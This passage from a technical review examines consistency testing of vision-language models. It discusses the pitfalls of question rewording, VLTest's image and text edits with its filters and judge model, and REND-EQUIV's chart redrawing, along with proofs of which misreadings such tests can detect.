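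| Source material | Similarity | Answers corrected | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, unchanged | | | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| Image and original question | 1.9 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 19% |
| Image and simpler sub-questions | 2.8 | 12% | 48% | 57% | 23% |
| Image, original question and sub-questions from a chat | 3.2 | 12% | 54% | 59% | 29% |
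| Image alone | 1.3 | 43% | 32% | 42% | 10% |

*Average similarity, share of answers that people corrected, and accuracy of three of the eleven models, from Singla and colleagues.*

By Claude's ratings, the new questions are generally not rewordings of the originals. Even the most similar group averages 3.2, and a 3 on the scale means that the two questions share an intent but differ in scope or level of detail. A further experiment supports this. When the researchers gave the models the original question and its correct answer, accuracy on the questions in the table's second row rose by only 8 points on average. If the two questions had been equivalent, the models would already have had the correct answer.

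The drops in accuracy are therefore not inconsistencies. Singla and colleagues say the drops must reflect how much each phrasing lets a model answer from memorised text patterns, but they acknowledge that the new questions could simply be harder. A test without images favours the second explanation. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 27 points between the original questions and those written from the image alone. Without the image, it answered only 8.7% of the originals and 3.9% of the new questions correctly, so it could rarely answer either kind from the text alone.

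The similarity ratings are still useful for building equivalence sets, because a tester could discard candidates with low scores. But a high score doesn't guarantee the same answer. A rater would probably find "Is every duck swimming?" and "Is any duck swimming?" very similar because they differ by one word, yet they can have different answers. The two descriptions of the bottle might look less similar despite having the same answer.

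### How rewordings go wrong

The published examples from VQA-Rephrasings, all written by people, contain several slips that a language model could also make. Each becomes clear with an image for which the two correct answers differ:

| Slip | Original | Rewording | Image that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost quantifier (invented) | Are all the ducks swimming? | Are there ducks swimming? | One duck is swimming and another is asleep |
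| Narrower scope | Are all the ducks swimming? | Are all of the ducks on the water swimming? | One duck is standing on the bank |
| Added presupposition | What game are they playing? | What is everyone playing? | Two people are playing tennis and a third is reading |
| More detailed answer | What kind of food is the green items? | What is the green food item known as? | Broccoli: "a vegetable" answers only the original |
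| Different form of answer | How high is the plane in the sky? | Do you know the plane's current altitude? | Any plane: "no" answers only the rewording |
| Different property | Is this a low calorie meal? | Is this meal healthy? | A large plate of salmon, avocado and nuts |

*Examples from the supplement to Shah and colleagues' paper, except the first rewording. The separating images are invented.*

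A quantifier is a word such as "all", "some" or "none". Losing one matters most in yes/no questions, where it can reverse the answer. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. When it is false, as with the person who is reading, the question has no straightforward answer, and a model whose answer points out the false presupposition would look inconsistent. A change in the level of detail usually leaves some answers correct for both questions. After the broccoli rewording, "broccoli" is still correct but "a vegetable" is not, so the set of correct answers shrinks. CARETS instead changed the level of detail in the question itself.

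Question pairs that people have checked can also differ in scope. One ConVBench example pairs "Are there more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road?" with "Is the number of people greater or less than the number of cars?" The expected answers are "no" and "less". Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" and "greater", which Jing and colleagues present as an inconsistency. But both answers could be correct if enough people were off the sidewalk. The second question also leaves out the possibility that the numbers are equal, in which case "no" would be correct but "less" would not.

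Faulty rewordings also reduce accuracy when they are used in training. Shah and colleagues trained models to give the original answer to automatically generated questions. The accuracy of one model, BUTD, fell from 66.8% to 62.2% when they used all the generated questions, but rose to 67.6% when they filtered them. The filter kept a question if the model gave the expected answer or if the question's numerical representation was very similar to that of the original.

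That filter would be too loose for a consistency test, because its first condition accepts any question with the same answer. For one photo and the answer "yes", the question generator wrote both "Is the bed made?" and "Is the wall white?" Both can be good training examples, but neither is a rewording of the other. The condition would also bias the test by keeping the questions that the model already gets right. VLTEST uses a stricter filter that requires two wordings to entail each other.

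A tester who can see the photo can sometimes keep an imperfect rewording. If every duck in the photo is on the water, adding "on the water" to the question doesn't change the answer. The tester then has to record that the two questions are equivalent only for that photo, because editing it to add a duck on the bank would give them different answers.

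## Checking every variant before counting a failure: VLTest

Most of the methods so far let some faulty variants into the test, and at best the tester estimates how many by checking a small sample by hand. VLTest, which Duan and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a check after the model has answered. If the model's answer is no longer among the accepted ones, a second vision-language model, the judge, checks whether the variant still has the same correct answer as the original. VLTest counts a failure only if it does.

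Testers of image classifiers already faced this problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports that a generated image can be valid without keeping its original label. For example, an edited 3 can become a valid 8. The study therefore had people decide what the images showed. VLTest has the judge check every case and people check a sample.

Duan and colleagues cover three tasks. In image-text matching, the model decides whether a caption fits a COCO photo. In visual reasoning, it decides whether a statement about two photos is true. In visual question answering, it answers questions from VQA v2. The main experiment uses two models per task, each trained specifically for that task.

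### How VLTest makes its variants

VLTest edits images with VQGAN, a neural network that compresses a picture into a grid of codes and can rebuild a picture from them. VLTest resizes each photo to 256 by 256 pixels, and VQGAN turns it into a 32 by 32 grid. Each cell holds one of 8,192 reusable codes for visual patterns. One code might stand for smooth blue sky.

To make a variant, VLTest finds the 15 most frequent codes in the grid and replaces each one everywhere it occurs. It ranks the possible replacements by similarity to the original code. At rank 1, it replaces all 15 codes with their nearest neighbours, and at rank 8,191 with the least similar codes. VLTest uses the ranks in the order 1, 4,097, 2,049, 6,145 and so on, so even a few variants include both slight and strong edits. Frequent codes tend to cover large areas, such as a wall or a tennis court, so the edits often change colours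 and textures across much of the picture.

For the text, a paraphrasing model generates five new versions. Another language model then predicts which words could replace each word, except names and numbers, if it were missing. VLTest replaces up to five words per version and keeps up to 4,000 results, chosen by a numerical measure of how close they are in meaning to the original. A predicted word can still change the meaning, as "blue" would if it replaced "red" in "a man in a red shirt".

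### Three filters

VLTest removes doubtful variants before the tested model receives them:

- The text filter keeps a rewording if a language model gives a probability of at least 0.80 that the original implies the rewording, and at least 0.80 that the rewording implies the original.
- The image filter keeps an edited image if its similarity to the original is at least 0.90. The score comes from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers.
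- The pair filter uses CLIP to measure how well the image and text match. For a matching caption or a true statement, the score must be at least 95% of the original pair's. For a caption that doesn't match, it may exceed the original score by at most 0.05.

The pair filter does not apply to false statements or to visual question answering, because a high match score doesn't show what the correct answer is.

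The text filter checks whether the original and the variant each imply the other. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains that checking only whether the original implies the variant does not penalise omissions. For example, "Two women play tennis on a blue court" implies "Two women play tennis", even though the shorter sentence omits the court.

Questions are neither true nor false, so implication between them needs its own definition. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) defines question A as entailing question B if every answer to B also answers A, completely or in part. If only complete answers count, entailment in both directions means that the two questions have the same answers. VLTest applies a model trained mostly on statements to the wording of the questions, without comparing their answers, so its result is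 only an estimate.

Two-way entailment also rejects some good rewordings. In the corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the pairs that annotators considered paraphrases were entailments in both directions. Losing good rewordings usually harms a consistency test less than keeping bad ones.

Duan and colleagues measured the filters on 6,000 unfiltered variants. Before filtering, 86.5% of the image variants and 78.8% of the text variants kept the correct answer. Among those that passed the image and text filters, the figures were 95.4% and 93.1%. Of the variants that kept the correct answer, the filters removed 9% of the image variants and 16% of the text variants. All these figures rely on the judge's verdicts, so a variant whose correct answer changed still counts as having kept it if the judge missed the change.

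### Four cells: the donut example

VLTest starts with an original that the model answers correctly. It tests up to 500 edited images with the original text and up to 500 rewordings with the original image, then up to 1,000 combinations. Each combination belongs to a set of four inputs, or cells. In one published example, the image edit changes the shading of some donuts:

| Image | Question | Model's answer |
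|---|---|---|
| Original | "What color are the donuts?" | Brown |
| Shading changed | "What color are the donuts?" | Brown |
| Original | "Which color do these donuts have?" | Brown |
| Shading changed | "Which color do these donuts have?" | Yellow |

*A failure that appears only when both edits are present, from Duan and colleagues.*

The "original" image in all four-cell tests is a version that VQGAN has compressed and rebuilt without replacing any codes. Rebuilding can change colours, small objects or text, and it alone changed the model's output for 4–9% of the originals used. If the tests used the untouched photo as the original, the edited image would differ from it in both the new shading and the traces of rebuilding, and either could explain a changed answer.

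The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, makes two separate checks on each edited cell:

- In the answer check, it receives the original, the accepted answers and the edited input, and decides whether the accepted answers are still correct. It can also declare the input invalid or decline to decide.
- In the output check, it also receives the tested model's answer and decides whether that answer is correct. This allows for correct answers in other words.

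The judge doesn't see the model's answer during the answer check because the word "yellow" could influence its decision about the donuts. For a joint failure, the judge must find that all three edited cells keep the correct answer and that the model is wrong only when both edits are present.

The table supports the verdict on the donuts even without the judge. The second and fourth rows show the same picture with questions that mean the same thing, so they have the same correct answer. If the new shading had turned the donuts yellow, "brown" in the second row would be wrong. One of the two answers is therefore an error unless both are acceptable, as they might be for golden-brown donuts, and ruling that out requires judging the colour.

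### Effects that add up

A failure that appears only with both edits doesn't necessarily mean that the edits interact. Each may weaken the correct answer a little, so that only the two together make the model switch. Let m be the model's score for the best accepted answer minus its score for the wrong answer it gives when both edits are present. If the effects simply add up, the expected margin with both edits is

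m(both) = m(image edit) + m(text edit) − m(original).

Suppose the margin is 2.0 for the original, 0.8 with the image edit and 0.9 with the text edit. The model still prefers the correct answer after either edit alone, but the formula gives −0.3 for the two combined, so we would expect a failure from their separate effects. If the margins were instead 1.5 with the image edit and 1.2 with the text edit, the formula would give 0.7, and a failure with both edits would suggest an interaction.

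Of the joint failures that Duan and colleagues could classify this way, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% were interactions. Most therefore reflect two separate weaknesses adding up rather than a special difficulty in combining images with text, but testing each edit alone would still miss them.

### Two safe edits that change the answer together

In 8.3% of the 110,152 joint inputs where the model's answer was no longer acceptable, the judge found that each edit alone kept the correct answer but the two together changed it. In an invented example, a photo of a dark blue tennis court has the caption "a blue court". The text edit changes the caption to "a dark blue court", and the image edit makes the court light blue. The caption still fits the photo after either edit alone, but not after both.

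The example works only because the two captions differ in meaning. If two questions have the same correct answers for every image, they also have the same answers for the edited image. An image edit that is safe for one is then safe for the other:

A(t(I), q′) = A(t(I), q) = A(I, q).

So unless the judge was wrong, each of these 9,183 cases contains a rewording that is equivalent to the original for one photo but not for all. The text filter should have removed it, since "a blue court" doesn't imply "a dark blue court", but an estimated probability of 0.80 allows such mistakes.

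### What people and the judge found

Across all image, text and joint edits, the models gave 148,314 answers that were no longer among the accepted ones. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. In 14.8% of cases the correct answer had changed, in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge could not decide, and in 1.4% the answer was correct but worded differently.

| Task | Confirmed failure | Correct answer changed | Invalid or undecided | Correct in other words | Confirmed failures that people accepted |
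|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text matching | 84.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Visual reasoning | 77.4% | 19.8% | 2.7% | 0% | 88.8% |
| Visual question answering | 82.5% | 12.1% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 93.9% |

*The judge's verdicts, calculated from Duan and colleagues' counts for two models per task, and the precision they measured with human labels.*

The correct answer changes most often in visual reasoning, probably because its statements often depend on counts and on words such as "all" and "both". A small rewording can make such a statement false.

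For the last column, nine computer science students from outside the research team labelled samples of the reported failures. Two students assessed each input independently, and a third settled disagreements. They decided on the correct answer before they saw the tested model's output, and they did not know the judge's verdict or which method had produced the input. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82 for the answer check and 0.88 for the output check.

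For joint failures, the students agreed with the judge in 89.5–94.6% of cases, depending on the task. Each of those figures is based on fewer than 40 examples. For visual reasoning, the 95% confidence interval is 75–97%. The students also reviewed 200 joint inputs that the judge had rejected and agreed with 85–95% of the rejections in each group.

The 85,390 joint failures come from only 600 pairs of an original and a model, an average of 142 per pair. VLTest found at least one joint failure for 98.2% of the originals, although only about 14% of joint inputs produced one. As with the any-change rate, testing 1,000 combinations per original makes at least one failure very likely.

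Duan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Image-text matching | Visual reasoning | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 169 | 148 | 250 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 136 | 112 | 176 |
| GPT-4o mini | 140 | 122 | 173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127 | 125 | 194 |

*Joint failures per 1,000 joint inputs, from Duan and colleagues.*

The GPT-4o mini and Gemini figures come from only 38 to 45 originals per task, with 50 joint inputs each. These two models can answer the same input differently each time, so the researchers repeated the relevant calls five times and counted a failure only if at least three answers were wrong. The human labels cover the task-specific models but not these four models, so the judge's precision on these four is unknown.

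### How far a raw count overstates failures

If a share p of the counted answers are real failures, a raw count is too high by 1/p − 1. VLTest's confirmation rates give these results:

| Edits | Confirmed as failures | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 86–92% | 9–16% |
| Text only | 77–87% | 15–30% |
| Both | 75–83% | 20–33% |
| All, with filters | 81.6% | 23% |
| All, without filters | 71.8% | 39% |

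*How far a raw count exceeds the confirmed failures, from Duan and colleagues. The last two rows cover one model per task.*

These figures exclude changes from one accepted answer to another, such as from "bike" to "bicycle". On visual question answering, 6.4% of all changed outputs were of this kind. Counting them would raise the overstatement for that task from 21% to about 30%.

The judge's errors also affect the estimate. If the precision the students found holds for all confirmed failures, and about 10% of the judge's rejections were mistaken, roughly 77% of the 148,314 answers were real failures. The raw count would then be about 30% too high, compared with 22% if every verdict were correct. For text-only models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports that 62% of flagged failures were real faults, so a raw count is 61% too high. Using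 a language model to make the edits did not remove the false alarms.

A small share of faulty variants can produce many false alarms, because a model that answers them correctly changes its answer and so looks inconsistent. According to the judge, only about 5% of image variants and 7% of text variants had a changed correct answer after the image and text filters, but such cases make up 14.8% of the answers VLTest had to check.

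This problem is worse for better models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants are faulty and a model correctly changes its answer on all of them. If it fails on 20% of the other 950, the tester counts 240 changed answers, of which 190 are failures, so the count is 26% too high. If a better model fails on only 2%, the tester counts 69 changed answers, of which 19 are failures, so the count is more than three times the true number. A rate of faulty variants that is tolerable for testing a weak model can therefore be too high for testing a strong one.

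### Changed answers that the judge misses

High precision means that most reported failures are real. Precision can be high even if the judge misses most changes in the correct answer, because real failures greatly outnumber such changes among the answers it checks.

By a rough estimate, the judge could have missed about a third of the cases in which the correct answer had changed. Weighted by task, the students' labels imply that about 8% of the 121,235 confirmed failures, or 9,600, were not failures. The judge also rejected 21,961 answers on the grounds that the correct answer had changed. If 90% of those rejections were right, it caught about 19,800 real changes. If all 9,600 mistaken failures were also real changes, it missed 9,600 out of about 29,400. The true share is probably lower, since some of the mistaken failures were correct answers in other words or ambiguous cases.

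That estimate covers only variants on which the tested model gave a new answer. Suppose the donuts do turn yellow, but the judge does not detect the change and the tested model still answers "brown". That answer is still on the accepted list, so VLTest records no failure. The students never saw such cases because they labelled only reported failures and rejected candidates.

The judge's contradictions are direct evidence that it missed changes. In 2.8% of the joint cases, it marked the accepted answers as still correct for an input with only one edit, then marked one of those answers incorrect. VLTest rejects these cases, and the students agreed with 85–90% of the rejections they reviewed, which suggests that the answer check had usually missed something that the output check caught.

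Duan and colleagues acknowledge that showing the judge the accepted answers could bias it towards finding them still correct. Having it answer each question from scratch instead would add its ordinary mistakes to the test.

### Small details in similar images

The image filter can't reliably detect changes to a small detail. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of similar images that have different correct answers to the same question. The average CLIP similarity within a pair was 0.95, above VLTest's minimum of 0.90. Scores from different versions of CLIP aren't directly comparable, and most of these images accompany maths problems, but the result shows that an edit can change the correct answer while barely affecting overall similarity.

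The filter works better on VLTest's own edits, where it removes about 70% of the image variants that the judge marked faulty. Those edits replace codes across much of the picture, so a harmful one often changes the overall impression too. The same filter would probably do worse on local edits, such as changing one digit on a bus. VLTest's safeguard is the judge, which has to check the question separately.

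### Photos at 256 by 256 pixels

Shrinking and rebuilding every photo removes detail before the test begins. At this size, the letters on the street sign in the invented photo would be about 3 pixels high, too small for the models in the eye exam to read reliably.

Rebuilding an image damages its text even more than shrinking does. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used text-recognition software to check which words were still readable after images passed through various compression networks. At 256 by 256 pixels, 93% of the words survived resizing alone. Only 21–40% survived the three networks that, like VLTest's, use a fixed set of codes and one grid cell for every 8 by 8 pixels. The comparison did not include VLTest's exact network.

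Duan and colleagues guard against this by having the judge compare each rebuilt photo with the original. VLTest excluded the 2–6% of rebuilt photos where the judge found that rebuilding had changed the correct answer. The students agreed with the judge on 95.6% of 90 sampled rebuilt photos. Excluding these altered photos makes the remaining tests fairer but removes some questions about small text. The researchers acknowledge that results could differ for high-resolution or text-heavy images.

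### Blind spots that models share

The judge's accuracy varies with the kind of question. In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 4 Maverick on pairs of images that look similar to CLIP but differ in an obvious way. It answered correctly for both images in 77% of pairs on average, with 92% for counting, 79% for colour and 56% for position. The position figure comes from only about 16 pairs, but position matters for VLTest because relations between objects were the main cause of 46 of the 180 joint failures that Duan and colleagues classified by hand.

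In VLTest, the judge has an easier task because it receives the original and its accepted answers. It still has to notice what changed, which is hard even for recent models. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models pairs of images and four descriptions, one of which stated a real difference. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly in 89.6% of cases. When an object had appeared or disappeared, no model exceeded 80%. Grok 4.3 chose "no difference" in 22% of cases, although every pair differed. The benchmark did not test Llama 4 Maverick, and many of the subtle changes to noise and texture would not affect the answer to an ordinary question.

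If only the judge misses a change, the tested model's new answer looks like a failure, and people can find the mistake by checking reported failures. If the tested model misses the change too, the mistake stays hidden. Duan and colleagues therefore chose a judge from a different family from all the tested models, and a CLIP version whose image encoder none of the tested models uses.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or architecture, so adding a second judge may help less than expected. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of text grading, language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. To find errors that the judges share,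 a tester would need people to check a random sample of all variants, including those on which the model kept its answer.

### Originals that the model already answers correctly

VLTest uses an original only if the tested model answers the rebuilt version correctly. Depending on the task and model, this left 61–84% of the sampled originals. The rule makes sense for finding failures caused by edits, since an edit can't have caused a wrong answer to the original. But it requires labelled answers for the originals, and not needing labels is one of the main advantages of consistency testing.

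The rule probably makes models look more stable than they are, because unstable answers are often wrong and VLTest excludes many of the questions that produce them. It also keeps questions that the model answered correctly by guessing. On a yes/no task, a model that can't tell whether a caption fits will be right about half the time, and almost any edit may change its answer. Such a change is a real error, but the edit only exposed uncertainty the model already had.

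Each model also has its own set of originals, the questions it answered correctly at the start. Qwen3-VL-32B had 20–29% fewer joint failures than Qwen3-VL-8B, but part of that difference could come from their different originals. Duan and colleagues report how many originals each task-specific model passed and warn against using the failure rates to rank models. A fairer comparison would use only the originals that both models answer correctly, with the same variants for each.

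## Charts redrawn from their data: REND-EQUIV

VLTest needs a judge model because a tester can't know in advance how an edit to a photo will affect the correct answer. Charts avoid this problem because a program draws them from a table of numbers. It can redraw the same table in another style, and a second program can compute the correct answer from the table. Khanbayov and Kurban built their benchmark REND-EQUIV this way in August 2026 and used it to work out which misreadings a consistency test can detect at all.

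### One table, many drawings

The benchmark extends a chart generator described in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). For each item, the generator makes up a table, chooses a question and computes the answer. In one item from its published dataset, *RENDEQ*, the question is which category has the highest value. The table gives 93.8 for South, 92.8 for Site D and lower values for three other categories, so the answer is South. The generator then draws the table as a chart in eight styles, which differ in features such as colours, fonts, gridlines, legend, resolution and plotting library (the software that draws the chart).

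A run of REND-EQUIV has 300 items, 50 for each of six chart families, such as pie charts and grouped bar charts. Besides the eight restyled versions, each item has one to three versions in which the style stays the same but the data or the axis changes. There are five such edits:

| Edit | Effect on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Multiply a series by a constant | Multiplies it by the same constant |
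| Add a constant to a series | Adds the same constant |
| Delete the largest category | Replaces it with the runner-up |
| Swap two category labels | Swaps the same two labels |
| Change the range of the axis | None |

*The five edits in REND-EQUIV, from Khanbayov and Kurban.*

These effects depend on the question. Deleting the largest category changes the answer to "Which category is largest?" but not to "What is the value for Site C?" The generator therefore gives each item only the edits that fit its question, plus the axis change as a control.

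The program guarantees that the table stays the same, but the model receives only the drawing. On a plot 300 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 100, the bars for South and Site D differ by 3 pixels, and at a third of that size they differ by 1 pixel. The answer computed from the table is still South, but a careful person might no longer be able to tell from the image. A tester has to choose the generator's settings for resolution and near-ties so that the smallest relevant difference stays visible.

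### Which styles are still unsafe

All the questions are about values, comparisons, trends or simple arithmetic. This keeps out questions about the style itself, much as MM-R³ did by asking for a description of the place in every restyled photo. With a wider range of questions, many of the generator's style changes would alter the correct answer:

| Style change | Question whose answer it can change |
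|---|---|
| New colours | What colour is the line for Norway? |
| Legend moved | Which corner is the legend in? |
| Bars in a different order | Which category is furthest to the left? |
| Pie chart rotated | Which slice is at the top? |
| Fewer marks on the axis | What is the highest number printed on the axis? |

*Invented questions for style changes that the generator can make.*

The question may have to change with the colours, as with CV-Bench's coloured boxes. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about "the red line", which has to become "the blue line" if the program redraws it in blue. It separates changes that preserve the link between names and marks, where the answer should stay the same, from changes that alter that link. Models were considerably better at keeping their answers after the first kind than at updating them after the second.

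A restyling program can accidentally break the link between a chart's data and its legend. *ChartRevise* (2026) describes a chart whose program sets the colours of the bars and the legend separately. An instruction to turn the blue bars orange can leave the legend blue, so a reader can no longer tell what the orange bars stand for. A moved legend may also cover part of the chart. *ChartAB* (2025) finds that models read data more reliably when colours change than when the legend position or text style changes, and notes that new colours do no harm as long as they are distinguishable.

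In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the plotting library had by far the largest effect. Two drawings of the same table produced different answers in 45.7% of cases when the libraries differed and 35.5% when they were the same. The researchers concede that changing the library is less purely cosmetic than changing the colours. Libraries can differ in how they place labels and axis marks, which may make one version harder to read.

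The generating program needs checking too. In one round of experiments, the software that exported one library's images failed because a folder name contained a space, so the generator drew every chart with the other library. It recorded each substitution, but nobody looked at the records. The plotting library, the most influential style factor, therefore never varied, and the mistake reversed one of the paper's results. Khanbayov and Kurban had compared how well agreement across styles and the probability the model gave its own words predicted whether an answer was correct. Agreement did worse for all three models with the faulty images, but with correct images it did better for two and about equally well for the third. The faulty sets were still valid equivalence sets, but they no longer tested what the researchers meant to test.

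### What restyling detects

The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, all from 2024 or early 2025. For 59–73% of the items, depending on the model, at least one of the eight styles produced a different answer from the others. Taking the most common answer across the eight styles (or the median, for numbers) raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 points over using a single drawing. Combining eight answers to one unchanged drawing barely helped, so many of the errors must depend on the style.

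A vote across styles can't correct a misreading that occurs in every style, and training on the vote can make the misreading worse. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answers to five kinds of chart, without using the correct answers. On two other kinds of chart, the trained model's answers agreed more often across styles, but its accuracy on single drawings fell by 8 to 19 points in all five training runs. When Chou and colleagues adapted models in this way, however, the models became much more consistent and slightly more accurate.

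### Why a consistent misreading passes

REND-EQUIV's main result describes exactly which misreadings go undetected. Suppose a model reads charts by some rule e, so that it answers e(a) when the correct answer is a. For a correct reader, e(a) = a, and for a reader that doubles every value, e(a) = 2a. Now suppose the tester edits the data so that the correct answer changes from a to φ(a).

1. On the original chart, the model answers e(a).
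2. The tester applies φ to this answer, and so expects φ(e(a)) on the edited chart.
3. The correct answer for the edited chart is φ(a). If the model misreads it by the same rule, it answers e(φ(a)).

The test detects nothing exactly when the two results are equal:

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

Mathematicians then say that e and φ commute, which means that applying them in either order gives the same result.

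In an invariance test, φ(a) = a for every a, so both sides of the equation are e(a), whatever e is. A misreading therefore passes if the model repeats it in every version, no matter how many styles are added. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the blind spot of invariance testing. Vohra and colleagues' test with colour maps for biomedical images has the same blind spot, because a model that makes the same wrong diagnosis under every map gets a perfect score of 0.

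For a worked example, suppose a bar has the value 30. The tester redraws the chart in another style, then triples every value, then adds 10 to every value:

| Misreading | Answer to original (correct: 30) | Restyled (correct: 30) | Tripled (correct: 90) | 10 added (correct: 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every value | 60 | 60, as expected | 180, as expected | 80 instead of 70: **detected** |
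| Adds 7 to every value | 37 | 37, as expected | 97 instead of 111: **detected** | 47, as expected |
| Doubles, then adds 7 | 67 | 67, as expected | 187 instead of 201: **detected** | 87 instead of 77: **detected** |

*Invented example: three misreadings and three tests. The expected answer is the one calculated from the model's first answer.*

The doubling reader passes the tripling test because doubling and tripling commute. Similarly, a model that always counts one object too many would pass a test that checks whether its count falls by one when an object is removed.

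### Two edits for linear misreadings

All three misreadings in the table have the form e(a) = αa + β, where α and β are constants. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that one multiplication and one addition are enough to detect every misreading of this form. If the tester multiplies the data by c, the model's answer differs from the expected one by

e(ca) − c·e(a) = (αca + β) − (cαa + cβ) = β(1 − c).

If c is not 1, this is zero only when β = 0. If the tester instead adds δ to the data, the difference is

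e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = (αa + αδ + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1).

If δ is not 0, this is zero only when α = 1. A reader that passes both tests must therefore have α = 1 and β = 0, so it is correct. The value of a doesn't appear in either result, so the proof holds for every chart value. A model that always gives the same number has α = 0, so it fails the addition test.

The proof assumes that the tester counts any difference, however small, but REND-EQUIV accepts a number within 5% of the expected one. Suppose a model adds 2 to every value, so it reads 30 as 32, an error of nearly 7%. When the data are tripled, it answers 92 instead of the expected 96, which is close enough to pass. It also passes the addition test, where its answer matches the expected one exactly. A larger multiplier would help only to a limited extent because, by the formula, when c is greater than 1, the difference as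 a percentage of the expected answer can never exceed the error as a percentage of the model's first answer, here 2/32 or 6.25%.

The benchmark's score weakens the guarantee further. The Equivariance-Consistency Score (ECS) is the share of an item's edits on which the model's answer matches the expected one. Khanbayov and Kurban usually treat an answer as unreliable if its score is below 0.5. If an item has the multiplication, the addition and the axis change, the doubling reader fails only the addition and scores 0.67. Its answer passes, although the theory guarantees that one of the edits exposes it. To use the guarantee, a tester has to treat an answer as unreliable after a single failure.

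### Swapped labels

Many questions have a category as their answer instead of a number. On these questions, a model that always mixes up categories A and B can pass the test with wrong answers. Suppose the question is which category is largest, and the correct answer is "A". The model answers "B". The tester then swaps the labels A and B, so the correct answer becomes "B", and the model answers "A". Swapping the labels in the model's first answer also gives "A", so the model passes. Uscidda and colleagues' training has the same problem with a model that always confuses left and right.

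A swap can miss other errors because it changes only two labels. If neither label is the correct answer or the model's wrong answer, both answers stay the same, and the test becomes an invariance test.

Khanbayov and Kurban recommend shifting every label by one place instead, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and the last label becomes A. In the example, the model first answers "B", so the tester expects "C". The correct answer is now "B", but the model again says "A", which exposes the confusion.

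There are m! ways to assign m labels to m categories, and the researchers count how many commute with each edit and so go undetected. The count is 2(m − 2)! for a swap and m for a full rotation of the labels, and both counts include the correct assignment. For six categories, that is 48 of 720 assignments for the swap and 6 for the rotation. The two edits are equally good for four categories, and the swap is better for three.

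They tested this by applying both edits to the same 150 six-category charts. The swap detected 8 label errors (5.3%), while the rotation detected 66 (44.0%). The rotation detected all but 2 of the errors the swap detected, plus 60 others. This is strong evidence for using the rotation, although it missed more than half of the errors.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts an eightfold fall in the number of undetectable rules, but the experiment measured a rise in the share of errors detected. Khanbayov and Kurban say that the eightfold improvement matches the prediction almost exactly, because 48 divided by 6 is 8, but the match is probably a coincidence. If a model were equally likely to follow any of the 719 wrong rules, 93% of those rules would fail to commute with the swap and 99% with the rotation, which is far less than an eightfold difference. The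 published benchmark still uses swaps.

### What the edits detected

The main experiments used the same three models, with 900 items for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1,500 for each of the others. Khanbayov and Kurban focused on confident errors, which are wrong answers to items where the model gave the same answer for at least 75% of the restyled versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 97 confident errors (10.8% of its items), all of which an agreement test would have accepted.

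| Edit | Prediction | Confident errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | High | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Add | High | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Delete the largest | Partial | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Swap labels | Almost none | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the axis range | None | 13 of 97 (13%) |

*Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from Khanbayov and Kurban, who made the predictions before measuring.*

The two numerical edits detected far more errors than the label swap and the axis change did, and this was also true for the other two models. The figure for the axis change is low partly because the researchers had selected errors that stay the same when the drawing changes.

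To avoid this circularity, they also classified 200 wrong answers by hand without looking at agreement. They judged 151 to be linear misreadings and the other 49 to be confused labels. The edits detected 92.1% of the linear misreadings but only 29.8% of the confused labels. However, any single wrong number fits some linear rule. A model that reads 30 as 36 may have added 6, multiplied by 1.2, or followed no rule at all. The check therefore confirms that the edits work better for numbers than for labels, but not that real misreadings are linear.

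The mix of errors also differs between charts and models. The score detected all 37 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confident errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts, where the researchers think the model confused labels. For InternVL2-8B, the label swap detected 52.5% of the confident errors it was used on, compared with 6.5% and 28.8% for the other two models. An earlier study of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, found the opposite order, with label changes detecting the most faults and linear changes among the fewest. Khanbayov and Kurban argue convincingly that what an edit detects depends on the errors the program makes, so an edit has no fixed strength.

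### Baselines and false alarms

A method can detect more errors simply by rejecting more answers, so Khanbayov and Kurban compared the methods at settings where each rejected 14% of correct answers.

| Method | Model calls per item | Confident errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with known effects (ECS) | 4 | 53.6% |
| Probability the model gave to its words | 1 | 25.8% |
| Spread of meanings in eight answers to one image | 9 | 25.6% |
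| Agreement among eight answers to one image | 9 | 23.1% |
| Agreement across eight styles | 9 | 0% |
| Agreement across styles and rewordings | 13 | 0% |

*Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from Khanbayov and Kurban. The third and fourth rows cover 39 errors and the last row covers 10.*

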